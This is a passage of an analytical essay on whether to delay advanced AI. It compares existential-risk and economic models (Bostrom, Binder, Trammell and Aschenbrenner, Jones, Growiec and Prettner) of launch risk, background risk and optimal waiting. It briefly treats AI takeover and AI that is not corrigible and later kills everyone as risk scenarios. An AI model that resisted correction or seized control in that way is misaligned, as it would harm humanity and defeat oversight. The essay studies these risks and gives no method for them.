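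A reader of Barnett's later argument concluded that, because we don't know what AIs would value, humanity should put off its replacement until someone has studied the question. Barnett thinks this ignorance is no reason to prefer delay, because AIs might turn out better than humans. On Bostrom's figures, though, humanity could still hand over to worthy successors after a year's delay and lose only about a billionth of the future's value, while a takeover by unworthy ones would probably be irreversible. Barnett's best answer is that safety work aims to keep AIs aligned with human interests, so a delay could entrench human control and make a later handover less likely. That is possible, but one year would have to entrench human control a great deal to outweigh what people might learn in that time.

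Other readers argued that most people alive today want humanity to continue, whatever the value of its successors. Barnett pointed out that people spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations. This is weak evidence, as one reader replied, because no individual's savings could noticeably affect humanity's survival. But an argument based on what living people want returns to the person-affecting view, which also counts their wish for longer lives.

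### A delay that never ends

A permanent halt to AI could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot hover for long. He thinks humanity will eventually either die out or develop the technology to spread through space. If that technology requires advanced AI, a permanent ban would lose almost everything the delay was supposed to protect.

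The chance that a temporary delay becomes permanent therefore counts against it in the same way as any other existential risk. Suppose a year of work lowers launch risk from 5% to 4.5%. The delay is then a mistake if it has more than about a 0.5% chance of never ending. A long but temporary halt is much less serious on this view. A thousand-year halt would lose about a millionth of a billion-year future, not counting the other dangers humanity would face in the meantime.

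### Letting remote value decide

Many people distrust an argument in which a tiny change in probability outweighs every ordinary concern. Suppose that a year's delay lowers launch risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. In expectation, that saves about 82,000 people alive today, but the delay may cause up to 62 million deaths. Waiting is still better by a factor of about ten thousand in Bostrom's arithmetic, because he includes people who might live around other stars.

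The far future is also hard to influence predictably. In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of humanity's future grows faster than our ability to influence it predictably shrinks. Nobody could know that a year of research had lowered launch risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, or even that it had not raised the risk slightly. With billions of years at stake, an error that small could reverse the conclusion about whether to delay.

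Bostrom gave similar warnings in 2014. New arguments had repeatedly reversed utilitarians' practical conclusions, so he advised them to assume that any new argument changes expected value by less than it seems. He also suggested weighting several moral theories by their probability, like parties with different numbers of seats in a parliament. A theory that counts people alive today would then have some influence, so patients who die during a delay would matter even to someone who thought total utilitarianism was the most likely theory.

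These doubts matter most when the expected gain in safety is tiny. If a one-year delay lowers launch risk by a full percentage point, it is worthwhile for the people alive today, even without counting the far future. The value of the far future determines whether to delay only when the risk reduction is too small to justify the deaths during that year.

### What follows for one year

For someone who accepts Bostrom's argument and expects human control to lead to a better future than an AI takeover, almost any real reduction in launch risk would justify a year's delay if lost time were the only drawback. A reduction of about a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough. Background risk during the year matters much more and can make delay the wrong choice. In 2014 Bostrom wanted AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would, but he said that anyone who expected another technology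 to wipe out humanity soon might want to try AI as early as possible. The same reasoning applies if the delay itself creates danger. If a year's delay lowers launch risk by half a percentage point but adds a full point of existential risk from war, it reduces the chance of a good long-run future, and waiting would be wrong on Bostrom's own principle.

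## Binder's timing model and the existential risks that continue during a delay

The longer developers wait to launch an AI system, the more time there is for some other catastrophe to happen. In 2021 Damon Binder built a small model of how long it is worth waiting given this yearly background risk, h.

In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it chooses. An aligned system protects humanity from every other danger and lets it achieve its full potential, while an unaligned one causes extinction. Humanity's only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible. Patients who die during the wait do not count, so the model suits the impersonal view much better than the person-affecting one.

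### The best date for a launch

Humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. If the background risk is constant, humanity survives T years of waiting with probability e^(−hT). If the launch risk has fallen to p(T) by then, the chance of a good outcome is

e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

Waiting a little longer raises this chance as long as the launch risk is falling by more than h × (1 − p) a year. This is the earlier rule for one more year, with the yearly loss L equal to h. Since 1 − p is never greater than 1, waiting is worthwhile whenever another year of work would reduce the launch risk by more than h.

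Binder then assumes that research removes the same share of the remaining risk each year, so that p(T) = p0 × e^(−rT). The launch risk falls at a yearly rate of r × p, which shrinks along with p. Waiting stops being worthwhile when r × p equals h × (1 − p), which happens at

p* = h / (h + r)

This p* is the highest launch risk worth accepting. If the starting risk p0 is above p*, the best wait is ln(p0 / p*) / r years. If it is below p*, the best choice is to launch immediately.

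In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and h is 0.1% a year, so p* is about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

In a second example, which is not Binder's, the launch risk starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, so r is about 0.223. If h is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 17 years, which lowers the launch risk to about 0.45% and raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 98%. If h is 1% a year, the best wait is about 7 years, the launch risk falls to 4.3%, and the chance of a good outcome is 89%.

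Most of the gain from waiting comes early. With h at 0.1%, the first year adds 3.9 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, and the first ten years add 16.9. The last seven years before the best launch date add only one more point, so missing that date by a few years makes very little difference. With h at 1%, the first year still adds 3.2 points. The two values of h give very different launch dates, but waiting one year is better than launching now in both cases.

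The condition for ending the delay compares launching now only with waiting a moment longer. If researchers are stuck today but expect a breakthrough in five years, a long wait may be worthwhile even if a short one is useless. Binder notes this limitation, which doesn't arise if research removes a steady share of the risk.

Binder also derives a limit on waiting that holds whatever the pace of research. Even if waiting removed all launch risk, humanity would still have to survive until the launch. If the chance of that is below 1 − p0, launching at the start would have been better. The longest wait that could be worthwhile is therefore −ln(1 − p0) / h. For a launch risk of 20%, this is 223 years if h is 0.1% and 22 years if h is 1%.

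In Binder's model, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the end, while launching offers some chance of survival. This conclusion depends on the background risk, h, never falling towards zero without superintelligence, which is a strong assumption over centuries.

### Governments that accept more risk

A government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it fears destruction in a nuclear war, its h may be much higher than the world's, and it will accept a more dangerous launch. Suppose a government puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, while the risk to humanity is 0.1%. In the example above, it launches after 7 years at a risk of 4.3%. Humanity would have been better off waiting ten more years. The early launch lowers humanity's chance of a good outcome by about 2.8 percentage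 points.

Binder concludes that publishing safety research can do harm. This government would hold back at a launch risk of 6%, but if a new technique cuts the risk to 4%, it will launch immediately, although 4% is still far too high for humanity. The harm depends on what would have happened without publication. If the government would have reached 4.3% by its own efforts within two years, publication has done little damage. But if a more careful developer would have launched a much safer system first, publication may have raised the risk to everyone.

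If a delay worsens international relations, the world becomes more dangerous and each government raises its estimate of h, the background risk it faces. Rival governments then become willing to launch advanced AI earlier and at higher risk.

### Estimates of the background risk

The best-known estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists them by century, and the last column below converts each to a yearly rate, assuming that rate stays constant.

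| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate per century | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
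| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| All of these, if independent | about 1 in 11 | 0.09% |

Nearly all of the total risk comes from engineered pandemics and dangers that are unidentified or that Ord did not list separately. The familiar dangers, such as nuclear war and asteroids, add up to only about 0.003% a year.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a similar total, setting today's existential risk at about 0.1% a year to match a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. It also reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural existential risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.0001%, which agrees with Ord's estimate.

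Of these estimates, only the one for natural risk is based on much of a historical record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the history of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival time of mammal species. No comparable record exists for engineered diseases or for dangers nobody has thought of. The agreement between Ord and Stern on roughly 0.1% is weak evidence because both numbers are largely judgements.

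Estimates differ enormously even for nuclear war, which people have studied for eighty years. One participant in a forum discussion put the yearly risk of extinction from it at about six in a trillion. Ord's figure is more than a million times higher. It includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh describes extinction as a case of Knightian uncertainty. Nobody can estimate its probability from many earlier cases, as insurers do with house fires. Leigh still thinks abandoning cost–benefit analysis would be a mistake, because the method gives economists a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

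How much this uncertainty matters depends on the launch risk. The table shows the value of h at which a one-year wait stops being worthwhile in Binder's model.

| Launch risk today | A year removes 5% of it | A year removes 10% of it | A year removes 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.52% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

At a launch risk of 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile even if the background risk, h, is ten times Ord's total of 0.09%. At a launch risk of 5%, if h were that high, waiting would be worthwhile only if research removed nearly a fifth of the launch risk each year. At a launch risk of 1%, Ord's figure is close to the break-even point, and nobody knows h precisely enough to say whether another year is worth it.

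### Whether current AI raises the background risk

Ord published his estimates in 2020, before AI systems could give much help to someone designing a disease. The danger has since become serious enough to affect what companies release. For example, Anthropic placed early limits on Fable 5's biology answers, though these reflect the company's concern and don't measure how much the risk has risen.

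The model can still show how large an increase would matter. If AI doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, h would rise from 0.09% to about 0.13% a year. If AI multiplied that risk by ten, h would be about 0.4%. In the example with a 20% launch risk and fast research, the best wait would shrink from 17 or 18 years to about 11, so a one-year delay would still be clearly worthwhile. If the launch risk were 5% and research removed only a twentieth of it each year, the tenfold increase would make waiting the wrong choice.

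Cyberattacks are less likely to cause an existential catastrophe by themselves, since people can repair computers and power grids, but they could contribute to one by interfering with nuclear command systems or disabling hospitals and laboratories during a pandemic. These effects would add to the risks already in the table and are even harder to estimate.

An increase in background existential risk counts against delay only to the extent that it would continue during the delay and a successful launch would end it. People misusing models already in service could cause such an increase. But if stronger AI models would make engineered diseases easier to produce, delaying those models also slows the growth of that danger.

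### Dangers that come with a new technology

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* separates nuclear war and other continuing dangers from those that may come with a particular invention, such as synthetic biology or self-replicating nanotechnology. If the continuing dangers were the only ones besides AI, a year's delay would remove about one percentage point of AI risk and add 0.003 points of other risk, a ratio of about 300 to 1. Humanity could then wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk from the continuing dangers.

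The paper adds up Ord's three largest non-AI risks and gets about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. It treats them as risks that continue during a delay. Its best argument for launching sooner is that aligned AI can help humanity safely handle the technologies behind these risks if it arrives before them. Otherwise, humanity has to survive those technologies without that help and then survive the launch of AI as well.

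A constant h describes such dangers only roughly. Suppose that the other technologies carry a combined risk of 8% and are equally likely to arrive in any year of the century. A one-year delay then has a 1% chance of letting them arrive before AI, which adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk, close to the yearly rate in the table. But if a dangerous form of biotechnology had a 50% chance of arriving next year, the same delay would add about 4 percentage points. The risk added by a delay in a particular year may therefore be far above or below the average, depending on which other dangerous technologies are close to completion.

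The paper points out that launching AI sooner, so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies, leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. It favors slowing those other technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. If governments slowed synthetic biology and AI together, delaying AI would not change the order in which they arrive. Coordination is difficult because a single optimistic laboratory could go ahead with something that everyone else had agreed to postpone.

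The paper's own rule is to accelerate AI if the other risks exceed about 1% a year, because a year of research lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. This rule slightly understates the case for waiting. The paper starts with a launch risk of about 50%, so an immediate launch would have only an even chance of ending the other risks. Under Binder's condition, the other risks (h) would have to be nearly 2% a year before acceleration was better.

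One reader doubted the paper's assumption of linear progress, under which cutting the risk from 2% to 1% takes about as long as cutting it from 50% to 49%. The pattern of progress greatly affects the best launch date. With h at 0.09%, the best wait under linear progress is the full 50 years, until the risk is gone. If research instead removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about 120 years, and the launch still carries a risk of about 4%. But both patterns cut the risk from 50% to 49% in the first year, so the case for a one-year delay is the same under either.

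### If aligned AI does not end the other risks

Binder assumes that a successful launch ends background risk for good. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the same assumption on the grounds that, by definition, an aligned superintelligence would not be dangerous itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate all other dangers. The reader who doubted the linear trend also questioned this assumption, seeing a case for a large reduction in risk but not necessarily for zero risk. The definition doesn't settle the question, because an AI might do exactly what its owners want while those owners prepare for war. Governments that see an aligned AI as a threat to their interests might also attack it, especially if it is only moderately more capable than humans.

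Let h′ be the yearly background risk that remains after a successful launch. Over any fixed period, a year's delay replaces one year at h′ with one year at h, so the yearly loss L becomes

h − h′

Only the risk that aligned AI would have removed should count against delay. If h is 0.1% and aligned AI would halve it, L is 0.05%, and the best wait in the example above rises from 17 to about 20 years. If the launch would leave the other risks unchanged, delay does not lower the chance of survival. If the launch would make them worse, for instance by setting off an arms race in new weapons, waiting has an advantage even when safety research makes no progress.

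### Technology and spending on safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the background risk changes with technology and safety spending rather than staying constant. They also argue that slowing all technological development usually makes long-run survival less likely.

They first assume that the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the level of technology. Inventions can raise it, as nuclear weapons did, or lower it, as vaccines do. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and humanity's chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). This chance is above zero only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually.

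If technology keeps advancing, humanity passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time in a dangerous range. Fifty years at a hazard of 0.1% a year add 0.05 to X, while crossing the same range in twenty-five years adds 0.025. Faster progress therefore lowers X, although the hazard may rise sooner and people at the time may think the faster progress has made them less safe.

If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration, but a permanent one may make survival possible. Stopping for good eventually leads to catastrophe in this model, because humanity would face the same positive hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end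 in catastrophe.

The assumption that risk cannot fall without new technology is the weak point. The United States and China could improve their relations, and countries could dismantle warheads or build more clean energy with existing technology. If such efforts kept reducing the risk, even a long halt need not be fatal.

Their next model also lets society give up some consumption to lower the hazard. When people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so they adopt dangerous technologies and the hazard rises. As they become richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they value their lives more. They then spend heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality.

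Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then declines. The probability of survival from today onward is about 65%, but this is not a forecast, because they chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see.

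In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, halting all technology for one year would lower it by about 0.07 points, a small loss even in a model built to show the dangers of going slowly. If safety work continued during the halt and reduced the launch risk by 0.1 points, it would more than make up for that loss.

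A rising hazard also changes Binder's result only slightly. If h starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year, as it does early in the simulation, the best wait in the example falls from 17 years to between 15 and 16.

### When faster progress raises the risk

Faster progress can raise cumulative risk if safety does not keep up. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is proportional to technology, but policies and tools that do not depend on technology reduce it by a factor of (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

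This is close to the situation that advocates of delay fear. They think alignment research needs a certain number of years, and that AI companies may build superintelligence sooner. If so, a delay would help because safety improves as time passes. But if alignment researchers can learn what they need only by studying more capable models, safety depends on technological progress instead, and stopping development helps much less. In Binder's terms, r would fall during the delay.

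Critics have also attacked the claim that richer societies will buy enough safety. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper "High Risk, Low Reward", the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft treats consumption as the driver of risk. Thorstad argues that the worst dangers plausibly come from technology, so willingness to consume less might not reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the newer model meets this criticism because it lets technology raise the hazard directly and allows safety policies to include bans on dangerous production methods. But the model still assumes that a society willing to give up enough consumption can lower the hazard despite advancing technology.

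Competition between countries is a more serious problem. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier 2019 draft, argued that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much their citizens consume. Two rich countries may both prefer a world without a dangerous weapon and still build it because neither trusts the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result assumes the best possible policy and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it.

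*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that an increasingly wealthy society will "pivot to safety", giving up some growth for a better chance of survival, and finds the idea consistent with the data. But it takes this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth. The two positions are compatible if a society can keep growing richer in most areas while holding back the few technologies that might destroy it. The paper suggests that doing so for several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon.

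Risk may also come from the act of developing a technology, as it does in the launch of a superintelligent system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Suppose that progress becomes twice as fast:

- If ζ is 1, the hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so cumulative risk stays the same. Each experiment has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, whenever someone carries it out.
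- If ζ is below 1, the hazard less than doubles, and cumulative risk falls.
- If ζ is 2, the hazard quadruples, and cumulative risk doubles. This could happen if running many dangerous experiments at once left too little time to learn from each.

Spending on safety can move the dividing line. With the values of the earlier simulation, and once society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 5, because a single safety measure may protect against several experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases works about equally well whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky research, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula gives too much weight to shared measures, so the high threshold should not reassure anyone about AI, where much of the work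 of making a model safe has to be repeated for each new model.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which growth rate would minimise cumulative risk and conclude that it is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, risks from development can make the safest rate finite, but any continuing risk from existing technology keeps it above zero.

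2PM presents this as a refutation of calls for a technological pause and concludes that waiting only increases exposure to danger. That goes well beyond the result, because the safest growth rate may still be lower than today's, and a safest rate above zero is no argument against temporarily halting one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study changes to the speed of technology as a whole. In the 2024 version, they say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may do more against pandemics than changing the pace of all research, and that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

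A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another forum discussion, doubted that rushing would work if AI made the peak of the risk curve high enough. A higher peak is a stronger reason to hurry if humanity has to cross it anyway and the danger grows with the time spent there. But the objection holds if most of the danger comes from the launch itself, because launching sooner does not reduce that danger and leaves less time to prepare. The participant also suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety to flatten the peak without slowing growth.

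Delaying only the most dangerous AI systems would let most other technology continue, along with the growth that pays for safety. The risk it adds is the background risk that an aligned AI would have removed during that year, plus the effect of losing any safety spending that the lost growth would have funded. On Ord's figures, the background risk is at most 0.09%. Attributing a larger risk to a one-year delay would require showing that another catastrophe is unusually likely in that year, or that the delay itself makes one more likely.

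## Jones's economic model of growth against extinction risk

Binder's model counts only survival, and the accelerationist case rests mainly on lives saved, but advanced AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for that wealth. He uses simple models to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, and doesn't claim to say whether anyone should shut AI down. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

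### How long to run a risky AI

A planner acting for everyone decides to run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate G, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. Survivors keep the final level of consumption forever. Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(GT))

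The first factor is the chance of survival. In the second, c₀ is today's consumption and u is utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of life at a given level of consumption. Being dead has a utility of zero.

Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

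δ × v < G

Jones sets G at 10%, five times the growth rate of the United States over the past 150 years. At that rate, running the AI for another year gains a tenth of a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of 6, or 0.06, and the planner runs the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 0.12, and the planner never switches it on. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so his result mainly shows how easily a small error in δ could reverse the decision.

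As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. With a 1% extinction risk, the planner stops using AI when this value, v, reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Best running time | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
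| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

### Why curvature decides

When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, no matter how rich people already are. Because v increases by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. The planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction to get that increase.

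When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling of 7, on a scale where life at today's American consumption scores 6. The first few years of growth provide much of the utility that wealth can add, but extinction would still reduce utility to zero, so the planner soon stops. When γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5.

Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. If γ is 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1.

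One objection is that the ceiling on utility may rise. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought today's medicines and electronics. If AI brings new kinds of goods, and not just more of the old ones, growth is worth more than Jones's utility curves imply.

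The yearly risk a person would accept depends on income as well as γ. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 and would want the AI switched on at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse if the risk were above 0.8%. Jones concludes that people in poor countries would be more willing to gamble. A global delay would therefore impose rich countries' caution on people with more to gain from growth, though a launch would expose everyone to the risk.

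### When AI also lowers mortality

In his second model, Jones considers whether to use the AI at all, rather than how long to run it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. The AI raises growth to 10% but carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone. With γ at 2, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even a singularity raises this limit only to 7.1%.

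If the AI also halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on utility does not apply here, because longer lives add years of well-being instead of making each year better. Jones says that mortality and extinction are "in the same units". His planner discounts the future at 1% a year on top of mortality, so halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future a third more valuable. That alone justifies a risk of 25%, and growth accounts for the rest of the 29%.

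These limits compare AI now with no AI ever, so they are a weaker argument against a one-year delay than they seem. A planner who would accept a 20% risk to avoid a permanent ban may still prefer to wait a year if that lowers the risk to 19%. Jones's equations also apply to a one-year delay, if the economy grows at its ordinary 2% during that year. The last two columns below show how far the launch risk must fall in that year to justify the delay.

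| γ | Does AI halve mortality? | Highest risk worth taking, compared with no AI ever | Fall needed if the risk is now 3% | Fall needed if the risk is now 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | No | 35% | 0.68 points | 0.37 points |
| About 1 | Yes | 57% | 1.09 points | 0.77 points |
| 2 | No | 4.9% | 0.14 points | Too risky to launch |
| 2 | Yes | 29% | 0.60 points | 0.26 points |

Even a planner who would accept a 57% risk of extinction to avoid a permanent ban should wait a year if waiting lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 19%. The reduction needed to justify waiting is smaller when the launch risk is higher, as it is under the simple rule for one more year.

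### Future generations

Both of Jones's models of growth and risk include future generations, though critics sometimes say he leaves them out. In the first model, population size and the discount rate cancel out, because a longer future increases the loss from extinction and the gain from higher consumption in the same proportion. In the second, they greatly change how much risk is worth accepting. Without medical gains, a planner who hardly discounts the future accepts almost no risk, even for a singularity. This result is consistent with Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste.

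Medical gains reverse this result. With γ at 2, when Jones cuts the discount rate enough to give distant people much more weight, the highest acceptable risk for a singularity that also halves mortality rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer. He holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. To show that the result doesn't depend on this faster growth, he imagines a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that gain.

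Neither figure is a reason to hurry. In the world with fixed births, a year's delay gives up one year of longer lives out of an endless future, so almost any fall in risk would justify it. In the 91% case, a planner facing a launch risk of 90% should still wait a year if doing so would lower that risk by little more than 0.01 percentage points. Longtermists can accept Jones's mathematics and still favour delay, as long as the delay is temporary.

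Jones mentions a reason for more caution. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger in both cases. If extinction is worse, as many people think, the acceptable risk would be lower.

### Adding a pause to the model

In Jones's first model, nothing grows unless the AI is running. Houlden changes two assumptions, adding 2% yearly growth without AI and spreading the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With γ close to 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. The planner gives up less by switching the AI off, because people keep getting richer without it.

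He then lets the planner pause before starting the AI, and assumes that safety work during the pause lowers the risk. In one exercise, the AI produces 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He reports that the pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the planner discounts the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, the pause adds 3.27% to the value of the future. In most other cases, he puts the loss at around 0.4%.

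Those losses seem inconsistent with the model as he describes it. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2%, a pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.9% should raise welfare by about 0.2%. The planner would run the AI for only two or three years in this case, so the pause avoids little risk and postpones little growth, but the gain from the avoided risk is larger than the loss from the postponed growth.

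Jones's last exercise lets the planner choose the length of the pause while the yearly risk falls by about 10% a year. The best pause was five years in one case and thirteen in another, which lowered a 1% risk to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. He originally found that no pause was worthwhile at higher values of γ. In August 2025 he added a correction saying that a coding error had kept the program from finding the best answer, and that a pause is optimal in some of those cases once the error is fixed. His original tables are therefore poor evidence against a one-year delay.

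### Other forms of extinction risk

A constant yearly risk treats AI as a state risk. If AI is a transition risk, stopping after 4.5 years may be impossible or too late. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, named after a popular term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare several patterns of risk. In their model, AI either takes over the main economic and political decisions or never does. If it does, very fast growth becomes possible. Otherwise, growth stays at 1.75% a year and AI causes no extinction risk.

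The table shows how much danger their planner accepts in exchange for 30% growth at a discount rate of 3%. An AI is corrigible if its goals can be corrected when circumstances change. An AI that isn't corrigible may start out friendly and become lethal later.

| Pattern of risk | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may kill everyone at once | Any risk below 100% | Up to 45% | Up to 0.28% |
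| AI may prove incorrigible and kill everyone after 50 years | Any risk | Any risk | Up to 1.2% |
| AI will certainly kill everyone at a known date | After 20 years or more | After 42 years or more | After 196 years or more |
| Yearly risk rises with consumption towards a ceiling | Ceiling up to 8.9% | Ceiling up to 1.7% | Ceiling up to 0.009% |

Their text mistakenly gives the first figure in the last column as 0.0028%, but their results give 0.28%. If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, with no ceiling, a planner with a γ of 1.5 accepts almost none of it. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1 and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

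Curvature explains only part of this caution. With γ at 2, Jones's planner accepts an immediate risk of 4.9% in return for 10% growth, but Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts only about 0.001%, even for 30% growth. This is mainly because Growiec and Prettner value life far more highly. They set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ at 1.5, present life already provides more than 99% of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If it were worth six, their planner would accept an immediate risk of about 16% instead of 0.28%.

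Jones's figure has better support, since it comes from the values regulators use for small risks of death, but nobody knows whether it also applies to extinction. Growiec and Prettner leave out longer lives, which would raise the acceptable risk if included. They also assume that humanity is safe from extinction without an AI takeover, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that existing dangers continue even if technology stops advancing. Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk is worth accepting to have the AI at all, so even their lowest figures do not settle whether to launch it this year or next.

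### Whether money can replace time

If governments could lower extinction risk by spending more on safety, they might not need a delay. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than yearly U.S. output per person of about $85,000.

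The best amount to spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In his main case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1% in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations. Giving weight to a future population the size of today's raises this to 29.5%.

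Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be more than $2 trillion a year. In a third of the simulations the best level was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The average therefore depends heavily on untested assumptions about how well spending reduces the risk.

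In Jones's formula, money and time are interchangeable, so spending 2% of GDP a year for five years removes as much risk as spending 1% for ten. More time still helps because people can spread the cost over more years. If the danger is five years away, the best spending is 16.9% of GDP a year, or about 0.85 years of GDP in total, which leaves a 0.78% risk. If it is twenty years away, the best spending is 10.2% a year, or about two years of GDP in total, which leaves a 0.62% risk. Each extra year lowers the remaining risk by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so in this model a delay would add little safety once governments were already spending this much.

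Real safety research is less flexible. Money can pay for more computers, more experiments and higher salaries. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, new researchers need training, and testers cannot study a model that does not exist yet. Doubling the budget will not halve the time these steps take. On the other hand, if a shortage of money is holding safety research back, more funding can bring progress without postponing any benefits, and it would also make a delay more productive.

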